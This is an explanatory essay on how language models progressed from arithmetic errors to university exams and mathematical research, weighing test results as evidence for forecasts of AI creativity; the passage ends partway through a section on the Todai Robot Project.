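# Language models from arithmetic errors to university exams and scientific research, as evidence for forecasting their creativity

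## What creativity means here and how test results could help forecast it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In 2020 the best of them could not reliably add two four-digit numbers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found by working with Anthropic's Claude. Forecasters use the many test scores from the years in between to predict what the models will do next. They also try to predict whether, and how soon, AI systems will regularly produce creative work, meaning work that is new and that people in its field find valuable. Test scores are harder to use for this prediction because most tests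 compare answers with a key, and there is no key for new work.

### How the systems arrive at an answer

Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, treats a language model as a function. Its input is a string of tokens, and its output is a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of one, so that "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, write out in full:

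p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that real text gets a high probability.

A model that has to give the product of 47 and 36 immediately can do very little intermediate calculation. If it first writes 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, those lines become part of its input, and only an easy addition remains. Such written steps are called a chain of thought. At first, users got models to write one by adding a phrase like "let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now train what they call reasoning models to write long chains of thought, with false starts and checks, before answering.

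An important part of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Take the equation 3x + 7 = 22. The model makes sixteen attempts to solve it, which differ because tokens are drawn at random. A small checking program puts each final answer back into the equation, and the five attempts that end in x = 5 pass. The training procedure then changes the parameters to make the token sequences in those five attempts more probable and those in the other eleven less probable. Over a great many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common. The method doesn't require written model solutions, but it does require problems whose answers a program can check. Checking is easy for equations and hard for a new theory, and researchers disagree about whether this requirement limits the models' originality.

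A research agent is a language model in a loop with tools. Liu gives the formula "agent = model + harness", where the harness is all the software around the model. The model writes a request, such as a literature search or some code to run. The harness carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that the model is still predicting the next token at every turn of this loop. But the harness makes a large difference. Liu reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on its own gave an incomplete answer to a combinatorics question, while GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in about five hours inside Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes proofs and another checks them. A description of what a model can do is therefore incomplete without the harness it was used in.

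### What a Lean certificate guarantees

Mathematics has an unusually strict way of checking language models' output. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel is a small program that checks every inference. A proof that the kernel accepts, called a Lean certificate, guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, whether a person or a model wrote it.

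A Lean file may contain an extra axiom, or the placeholder "sorry", which stands for a missing step, so careful users print the list of axioms behind a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what users must still trust after the strictest check: the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel and the checking software around it, and the absence of human error in the formal statement.

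In practice, the formal statement deserves the most attention, because Lean cannot check whether it matches what its author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger "specification risk". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gives an example from problem 741 of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, part of which concerns "density", a word with several technical definitions. An AI agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third. Both formal proofs can be correct, but a reader still has to decide which one answers Erdős's question.

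A certificate also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or important, or whether anyone understands the proof. In August, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human could explain. Three months later, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as roughly 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note.

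### Benchmarks and how they fail

Much of the other evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They let researchers compare models with one another and with earlier ones.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. If they all score 97 or 98 percent, the differences between them may come only from mistakes in the answer key. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes scores in many fields climbing from about secondary-school level toward expert level, making one benchmark after another obsolete. A long curve of AI progress therefore usually combines different tests, and somebody had to decide how to join them.

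A benchmark that still looks hard can also mislead if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, because the model can then score by recall. This is called contamination. For research problems, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum that runs from reproducing a published solution toward recombining known results and techniques. Recombination can be legitimate research, and much of human mathematics is done that way. They admit that it can be hard to place a given solution on the spectrum.

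### Novelty, value and Boden's three kinds

Many researchers in this area use the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which she gave in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* that science needs both, because novelty without value gives arbitrary ideas and value without novelty gives redundant ones. For example, a random string of chemical symbols is new but worthless, while a correct exam answer has some value but isn't new.

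Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them, even if others had them before, from ideas that are new in history. Forecasts of scientific progress concern historical novelty, so creative capability here means the ability to produce work that is both new in history and valuable by the standards of its field. Personal novelty is still some evidence of this ability, because a model that derives a known theorem it has not encountered has done more than recite it.

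Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas for the first time, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity searches within an accepted set of rules, as when a chemist finds a useful new molecule among the enormous number that a theory of chemistry permits. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Friedrich von Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene is a ring, breaking the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she compares exploring to turning onto a small road already on the map, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway.

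Boden concedes that the border between the last two kinds is blurred, since even a trivial change of rule permits something that the old rules excluded. She also thinks that the vast majority of what creative scientists do is exploratory, and that Crick and Watson spent most of their time that way. A forecast that AI will "become creative" can therefore be right about one kind of creativity and wrong about another, and the kind it gets right can still matter a great deal.

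Ranking the three kinds of creativity by how hard they are for machines is risky. In 2009 Boden judged combination the hardest to model, because it draws on vast worldly and cultural knowledge that no program then had. Language models now absorb much of the written web in training, which has shrunk that obstacle more than she could have expected. In April 2026, Franceschelli and Musolesi wrote that AI agents are capable of combination and exploration but not transformation. They added that nobody knows how to test for transformation properly, which makes it hard to check their claim that agents lack it.

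### From scores to a forecast

The argument from test results to future creativity has three steps:

1. Scores have risen along a measurable path.
2. The path will continue.
3. The ability behind the scores is the ability that creative work needs.

The rise in test scores is well documented. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Disputes about contamination (test questions appearing in the training data) or about how to link scores from different tests are disputes about data.

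Jedlička calls it uncertain whether such trends will continue, but forecasts based on them can be tested fairly quickly. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy reasoned that because machines had passed humans at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. With only two data points behind it, the forecast sounded like a joke. *Calabi-Yau at 50* now calls it conservative. One lucky extrapolation does not prove that the method works, but it is a reason not to dismiss such trends.

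The forecast depends most on the claim that test-taking ability carries over to creative work, which is usually called transfer. Even if the first two steps were beyond doubt and every future model got full marks on every exam, we would know no more than before about whether any of them will produce a new theory, and another test result would not help. Examiners know from experience that people who solve hard set problems are often good at research too. That experience comes from human minds and human schooling. The same pattern may hold for language models, but we would need evidence that it does.

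Tao has a similar worry about mathematics as a whole. Solving problems, building theories and training students used to advance together, so mathematicians could take progress on one as a sign of progress on the rest. He expects that heavy optimization for one will stop them from advancing together, and he thinks AI companies have financial reasons to optimize for whatever they can benchmark and quote.

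Contest problems also differ from research problems. Liu observes that a contest has a fixed syllabus, a guaranteed solution to every problem and a large archive of past papers to train on. A research problem may be unsolvable with existing methods. A technique that worked on the last problem often fails on the next, one wrong lemma can waste all the work built on it, and it is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. Liu divides research into six stages, from discovering a conjecture to applying the result, and the agents in his notes address two of them, solving and verifying. Even a benchmark made entirely of open problems, which a field has stated but not yet answered, does not test problem posing, which is choosing or inventing the question. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much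 harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it.

Mathematicians are now arguing about whether AI's results on existing problems can support forecasts of its creativity. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medalist, predicted in July 2026 that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) objects that the announced proofs, even when correct, "do not by themselves justify" the prediction. The objection is logically correct, but some results are much closer to creative work than others. An exam mark shows almost nothing of what creative work requires. A solution to a problem that experts had cared about and failed to solve for decades is already new and valuable, though it doesn't show that AI can pose problems or build theories.

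### Four questions for any result

How much a result supports a forecast depends on whether someone already knew the answer, how much people steered the model, who judged the result, and how many failures there were for each reported success.

It can be easy to miss that a result was already known. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, but one of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 Olympiad selection test. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly through an enhanced form of literature search, which is useful but weak evidence of originality. The earlier work may also be unpublished. Liu notes that after OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, some specialists asked whether the central ideas had come from their own research, which they had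 not yet made public.

Human steering ranges from just stating the problem to weeks of expert conversation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades it on a scale from 0, where AI performs only the calculations and searches that someone requests, to 5. At level 4, a system formulates its own subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined. The scale measures only human intervention, so a result's level doesn't show how important the result is. Steering matters especially for creativity because the new idea may have come from the prompt. Franceschelli and Musolesi see a strong correlation between how creative a prompt is and how creative the output is.

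The judge may be an answer key, the Lean kernel, a panel of experts or the company that built the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, but former medalists graded OpenAI's solutions, while Google's were officially certified. The second round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, used thirty expert referees in a double-blind review. Unlike Lean, they could assess novelty and exposition, though with some subjectivity. The amount of human involvement does not show how well a result was checked. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) notes that an agent may do most of the work under strict verification, while a paper in human prose may contain steps that nobody checked independently.

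Failures are the hardest to find out about. "Successes are announced and failures are not", Tao writes, and a success rate can't be calculated without counting both. OpenAI provided a rough denominator in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their denominator in advance by giving each of five models one attempt at each of 68 open Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many on larger budgets, brought its total to five and the computing bill to over $220,000, while 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems failed. Epoch AI (2026), the research group behind the benchmark, has since listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, with or without AI, but nobody has counted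 the failed attempts for that larger total.

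## Arithmetic tests: what models got wrong, why, and how far it was fixed

Arithmetic involves no originality, but tests of it give unusually clear evidence because researchers can generate as many new problems as they like and mark the answers exactly. The results are still easy to misread, because how hard people find a task doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for models. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI won medals at mathematics contests, while models from the same companies still got long additions wrong.

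### GPT-3's ten tests

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems. Every prompt began with 50 solved examples, and only an exactly correct answer counted.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
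| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 21.3% |

GPT-3's accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit addition to about 25% on four-digit addition, even though the procedure is the same and only takes longer. Yet the model had not simply memorized its answers. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, they found only 17. The search covered just two ways of writing a sum, so it may have missed some. But the wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a failure of memory.

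The scores also depended on the prompt and the model's size. With an instruction but no solved examples, GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right and 4.0% of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters, compared with the full model's 175 billion, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and under 10% of everything else.

### Why a simple product is hard

Part of the trouble is how numbers are split into tokens. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5's software splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remainder in a shorter last token. So 8765 becomes "876" and "5", while 43210 becomes "432" and "10". Here "876" stands for 8,760 and "432" for 43,200, but the model can determine that only from the tokens that follow. This makes it awkward to line numbers up from the right, as people do when they add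 on paper.

Carries also run from right to left, while a language model writes from left to right. Take 127 × 82:

127 × 2 = 254  
127 × 80 = 10,160  
254 + 10,160 = 10,414

In the last line, the tens add up to 5 + 6 = 11, so a 1 carries into the hundreds, which become 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A model that has to give the product immediately must write the leading digits, 104, before the last two. The 4 will be correct only if the model has already computed the carry. It also has to keep both partial products, 254 and 10,160, in its internal state without writing them down.

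In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this multiplication and told it to answer with only the integer. The model had correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, but here it answered 10,314, which is what you get if you omit that carry.

One wrong answer can't show how GPT-5.2 multiplies, but Sato has broader evidence from seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On all products up to 99 × 99, the smallest model scored 55.0% and the largest 98.6%. Of the smallest model's errors, 58% were off by a multiple of ten up to 100, as slips in long multiplication often are, compared with 90% of the largest model's. The smallest model also did somewhat better on products that appeared more often in a large collection of web text (a correlation of 0.27), while the largest showed almost no such link (0.04). Part of that drop is probably because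 the largest model made so few errors that they could hardly correlate with anything. Still, both measures fit Sato's view that the larger models recall less and calculate more.

### Can a transformer learn to multiply?

In 2023 it was reasonable to suspect a limit in the transformer itself, the neural-network design behind today's language models. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT 55%. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Neither adding worked steps to the training examples nor a much longer training run, which cost $50,000, fixed the failure on larger problems.

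Even the wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. A model can get these digits by a shortcut. For example, the last digit of 127 × 82 depends only on 7 × 2 = 14, so it must be 4. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of calculations from their training data and did not learn the general procedure. They suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on tasks with many dependent steps, and that telling a model to work step by step could not remove the limit.

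Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, located the difficulty more precisely by taking apart a small transformer that did learn. Their task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ in one number and bⱼ in the other. The calculation for position k of the answer is then:

sₖ = sum of all products aᵢ · bⱼ with i + j = k  
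tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁  
digit cₖ = the last digit of tₖ, and carry rₖ = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down

For 127 × 82, the running totals tₖ are 14, 61, 24, 10 and 1. Their last digits, 4, 1, 4, 0 and 1, are the digits of 10,414 from right to left. Each total contains all the information from the columns to the right that is needed to compute the next digit, so a model that can track these totals can multiply.

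A model with two layers, trained in the ordinary way on questions and answers, got under 1% of the products right, and one with twelve layers did no better. Bai and colleagues wrote all numbers with the last digit first so the model could handle carries in their natural order, but this was not enough. The model learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never learned most of the middle ones, which depend on the most partial products.

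The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when its first training examples included the written working and the researchers then removed that working a few tokens at a time. By the end, the training examples contained only the question and the answer, so the network had to do the steps internally. Bai and colleagues worked out roughly how it did this. The first layer combined pairs of digits, one from each number, and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieved the products needed for each answer digit. The researchers then tried a more direct remedy, adding a training target that trained the network to predict the running totals. This raised accuracy to 99% without any written working.

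So a very small transformer can multiply four-digit numbers, but the usual training method fails to find the solution. This weakens the case for an inherent limit, though it doesn't refute all of Dziri and colleagues' finding. They found that GPT-3 failed on problems longer than those it had trained on, while Bai and colleagues tested their network on new problems of the same length as its training problems.

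### Written steps and word problems

In most uses, a language model doesn't have to do everything internally, because it can write out intermediate steps in a chain of thought. GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school word problems, shows why this helps. A problem of this kind might be: Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 9 pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 friends; how many does each friend get? The steps give 48, 39 and 13, and each is easy. But GPT-3 solved only 21.3% of problems like 6 + (4 × 8), where it had to combine just two easy steps without writing them out.

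In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) credit such reasoning chains with large gains on many benchmarks. Ni's August 2026 survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, puts the leading models above 95% on GSM8K, so the benchmark is saturated.

Some of that score could come from familiarity with published problems. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test, checks for this by changing the numbers in GSM8K problems to make thousands of variants. Its companion, GSM-NoOp, adds numbers that don't affect the answer. Anyone who understands the pencil problem should still be able to solve it if Maya gives away 12 pencils instead of 9, or if the text mentions that a pencil costs 30 cents. According to Ni, the models were fragile to both kinds of change.

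When a model gets a problem wrong after its numbers are changed, it may have partly memorized the published version, or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. Adding irrelevant numbers does not change the arithmetic, so errors on those problems suggest that the model had not understood which quantities mattered. In both cases, good benchmark scores overstated how well the models would do on slightly different problems, and the difference between those problems is much smaller than the difference between an exam and research.

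### Sums of a hundred digits

Bie and colleagues, all at Google, tested how well models add as the numbers get longer. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, which gave each model 10,000 sums. The prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The marking was lenient, since a response with several numbers counted as correct if any one of them was right. Even so, every model that could not run code fell well below full marks as the numbers grew, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits.

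Two kinds of mistake accounted for most of the failures. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, adding 555,555 and 123,456 with the first number shifted one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close-carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. Together, the two kinds made up 87.9% of errors by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

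The misalignments were related to how numbers were split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, which split evenly into three-digit tokens. But the models that read digits one at a time made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help as long as no shorter ones are mixed in.

Running code almost removed the problem. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually calculated the sum with a few lines of Python. It still made occasional errors, when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

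For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model. Suppose that each risky column goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A sum with n such columns then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.02, the chance of a correct answer is about 82% (0.98¹⁰) with 10 risky columns and about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) with 50. Roughly a fifth of all columns are risky, so these sums would have about 50 and 250 digits. Bie and colleagues tested this error model on sums with exactly 15 close carries by checking where the first carrying error occurred. The pattern was often close to the prediction, though several systems made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

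The AI researcher Yann LeCun had proposed the same formula in 2023. Applied to language models in general, it implies that they would almost certainly fail at any task with enough steps. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false.

- **p stays fixed.** If training cuts the error rate per step from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of getting through 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. A modest change in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability.
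- **Errors are independent.** The four-digit multiplier that Bai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way got about 81% of individual digits right. Independent errors would have left it with 0.81⁸, or 19%, of its eight-digit answers correct. It managed about 1%, because its errors were concentrated in the middle digits and nearly every answer contained one.
- **Nobody corrects an error.** A mathematician also makes slips in a 50-step argument, but rereads it and repairs them. A model that writes out its reasoning has a chance to do the same.

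### What more reasoning adds

Kreitner and colleagues measured the effect of longer reasoning directly. They gave eight leading models 500 problems of each type of calculation, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits, and told the models not to use a calculator or code. They tested GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| GPT-5 on | Correct, minimal reasoning | Correct, maximal reasoning | Average tokens, minimal and maximal |
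|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 and 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 and 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 22 and 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 21 and 19,709 |

GPT-5 can therefore multiply in one setting but not in the other. The successful setting uses more than 400 times as many tokens. Its success is evidence against Dziri and colleagues' claim that step-by-step work could not overcome the difficulty, at least for numbers of this size.

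Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out hidden tool use by GPT-5, so its scores are an upper bound on what it can do without tools. That doubt applies less to models whose parameters anyone can download, and they improved too. DeepSeek v3.1, for example, went from 20.2% to 63.6% on multiplication. But long reasoning did not guarantee success. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens per multiplication than GPT-5 and got only 42.2% right.

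They also tried to reduce how much models need to write by using BitTokens, an encoding that represents each number as a single token built from the binary format that computers use. A model of only 117 million parameters, trained heavily on arithmetic with this encoding, learned basic operations almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the usual way of splitting numbers into tokens causes part of models' weakness at arithmetic.

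GPT-5's 98.4% on addition is consistent with its failures in Bie and colleagues' test, where the sums ran to 100 digits and the prompt asked for only the answer. Bie and colleagues do not state how much reasoning the models could do before replying. Sato tested GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, in January 2026, so its error on 127 × 82 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ni still describes elementary numerical errors as common across leading models, but much of the research in Ni's survey is from 2025 or earlier.

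### Human orderings of difficulty

Unreliable arithmetic has not stopped language models from solving harder mathematical problems. Their Olympiad successes of 2025 came at about the time when leading models, as Bie and colleagues found, could not add long numbers reliably. These results contradict Ni's argument that complex mathematical reasoning "necessarily rests on the bedrock of reliable elementary arithmetic" because one wrong number can ruin a flawless chain of logic. Ni's warning is still sound for someone who wants a model to total an invoice without a calculator.

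Few proofs require anyone to add hundred-digit numbers, and a model that needs such a sum can run a program. A language model learns arithmetic and proofs from the same text, and how hard a task is for it depends on things like how its tokens divide the problem and how many steps it must take without writing them down. People learn arithmetic years before they learn to write proofs, so we tend to treat it as a foundation for everything later. In 2020, GPT-3 got only 9 or 10 percent of five-digit sums right, and a forecaster who concluded from this that research mathematics must be many decades away would have been badly wrong.

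Optimistic forecasters can make the same mistake. People who can solve hard exam problems can usually add, but language models have solved such problems while still getting addition wrong. Doing well on exams may therefore not mean that a model can do research, even if the two skills go together in people.

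## University and professional examinations taken by language models

Exams are the most familiar evidence of the models' progress, because nearly everyone has taken one and knows roughly what a good mark means. In 2020, GPT-3 got fewer than half the questions right on a broad multiple-choice test. In 2026, a later OpenAI model scored 50 points more than the best applicant to the University of Tokyo's medical track. The studies in between differ in who wrote the questions, who marked the answers and which people the researchers compared the model with, and these choices greatly affected some famous results.

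### A multiple-choice test in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools.

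Each question has four options. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and took the most probable letter as its answer. Pure guessing scores 25%. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which implies that k, the share of answers it knew, was about 25%. Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4, or a k of about 82%. The formula is crude, since a test-taker can often rule out an option or two, but it suggests that the raw scores understate the change. The score roughly doubled, while the estimated share of known answers more than tripled.

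People hired online without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert level at about 89.8%, using top candidates' marks on the original exams and educated guesses where they had no data. GPT-4 came close to this standard, which no single person could meet because nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects.

GPT-3 could also state a rule without being able to apply it. It correctly listed the order of operations, starting with parentheses, but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3 instead of 4. A teacher can reasonably expect a pupil who recites the rule to get that calculation right.

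### The bar exam and the choice of comparison group

To qualify as attorneys, law graduates in many US states take the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions with essays and a practical writing task. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), Bommarito and Katz found that an earlier GPT model trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part. Three months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the whole exam, around the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

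GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam depends on which group it is compared with. Eric Martínez re-evaluated the original estimate in 2023, and *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarizes his findings. The same performance put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and at the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys. Martínez traced the original estimate to February sittings, which attract many people who have already failed once.

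A percentile can fall this far without any change in the score. Suppose 100 candidates take an exam and 42 fail, and a model passes with a higher score than 68 of them. Those 68 include all 42 who failed, so the model outscored 26 of the 58 who passed, which puts it at the 45th percentile of that group.

All three percentiles can be right for their own comparison groups. The score is enough to tell whether GPT-4 could pass the bar, but attorneys are the better comparison for someone considering using it for legal work. On the written parts, GPT-4 was only at the 15th percentile of attorneys. This is the bar result most relevant to forecasting creative work, because essays, unlike multiple-choice questions, require the writer to build an argument.

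*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, raises a different objection, that GPT-4 had presumably seen all earlier bar questions and their answers in training. It also incorrectly states that OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention whether it checked for this. OpenAI reports that, for each exam, it removed the questions it found in the training data, scored the rest separately and reported the lower of that score and the full-exam score. This deals with copied questions, but it probably does less about old questions that test the same legal point with different names and facts.

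The bar was one of more than thirty exams and tests in OpenAI's report, and GPT-4's results on the others varied enormously.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's estimated percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 154 / 170 | 169 / 170 | 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 / 400 | 298 / 400 | 90th |
| SAT Math | 590 / 800 | 700 / 800 | 89th |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 54th |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd |
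| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 260 | 392 | below 5th |

GPT-4 scored near the top in the verbal part of the GRE and average in the writing part. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the bar exam score rose by 85 points, but the marks for GRE Writing and English Literature stayed the same. Those marks may be too coarse to show a small improvement. Still, a forecaster who had seen only the bar result in 2023 would have expected better essays too.

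### Marking the models' papers alongside students'

OpenAI marked simulated exams, but in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) entered ChatGPT in a real one, a second-year algorithms exam at the University of Tübingen. They gave the model the exam's source text, including the code for the figures, copied its answers by hand onto an exam sheet, and added the sheet to a pile of about 200 students' papers. Ten teaching assistants, who did not know about the experiment, marked one exercise each.

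ChatGPT scored 20.5 out of 40, with 20 needed to pass. One assistant missed a partial mistake when marking, and catching it would have lowered the score to exactly 20. GPT-4 later scored 24, about the same as the average student, but this time the marking was not blind.

Bordt and von Luxburg found that ChatGPT gave a very good answer on dynamic programming, a technique for breaking a problem into overlapping smaller ones, where students tended to struggle. It did badly when it had to show the workings of standard algorithms, which were among the easiest exercises for the students. As the arithmetic tests also showed, tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for a model. Bordt and von Luxburg warn against concluding that ChatGPT understands computer science, because solved exercises much like theirs are widely available online.

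At the University of Reading, Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who had not been told, flagged very few of these submissions and on average gave them better grades than the real students' work. The real students sat the exams unsupervised, so some of them may also have used AI, which makes the comparison with human work less reliable than the one in Tübingen.

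*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, using eight different prompts for each question. GPT-4 got 55.9% right when it answered directly and 65.1% when it reasoned step by step first. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 65.8%. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed 89% of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their open ones. Raising the pass mark to 70% reduced the multiple-choice figure to 38%.

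GPT-4 also marked most of the open answers. Borges and colleagues had teaching staff mark a sample and found that GPT-4's marks were about 2.75% higher, which is too small a difference to change the overall results.

They also report a higher figure, 85.1%, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the eight answers was correct. A student who can recognize a right answer might score that high with GPT-4's help, but it isn't the model's own score. Repeated attempts can easily inflate a result when somebody else picks out the correct answer. Eight random guesses at a four-option question, for example, will include the right option 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), though GPT-4's answers were much better than random guesses.

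In a 2023 paper, GPT-4 appeared to get a perfect score on questions from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. Three MIT students checked the questions and the code, and found that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been a warning. Some prompts also contained solved examples that were almost the same as the question. GPT-4 marked its own answers with the official solution in view, and if it marked one wrong, the program tried another prompt, so the search for an answer depended on the answer key. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence of how GPT-4 would do on an MIT exam.

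### The University of Tokyo, 2016 to 2026

The longest record of attempts on a single target comes from Japan. In 2011 the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo started the Todai Robot Project ("Todai" is short for the University of Tokyo). The project aimed to score high on the national multiple-choice admission test by 2016 and pass the university's own exam in 2021, according to *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (NII Today, 2013).

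Todai Robot was a collection of programs for different subjects, built by different teams. *東大２次模試の数学で偏差値 76.2を記録！* (2016), from Nagoya University and the National Institute of Informatics, describes the mathematics program. It translated the Japanese text of a problem into formulas and then applied quantifier elimination, which turns a statement about unknown numbers into an equivalent condition without them. For example, "there is a real number x with x² + ax + 1 = 0" becomes a² ≥ 4. In 2016 the program completely solved four of the six problems in a mock University of Tokyo mathematics paper for science applicants, with no human help. It scored 80 out of 120, while the students who took the same paper averaged 30.8.

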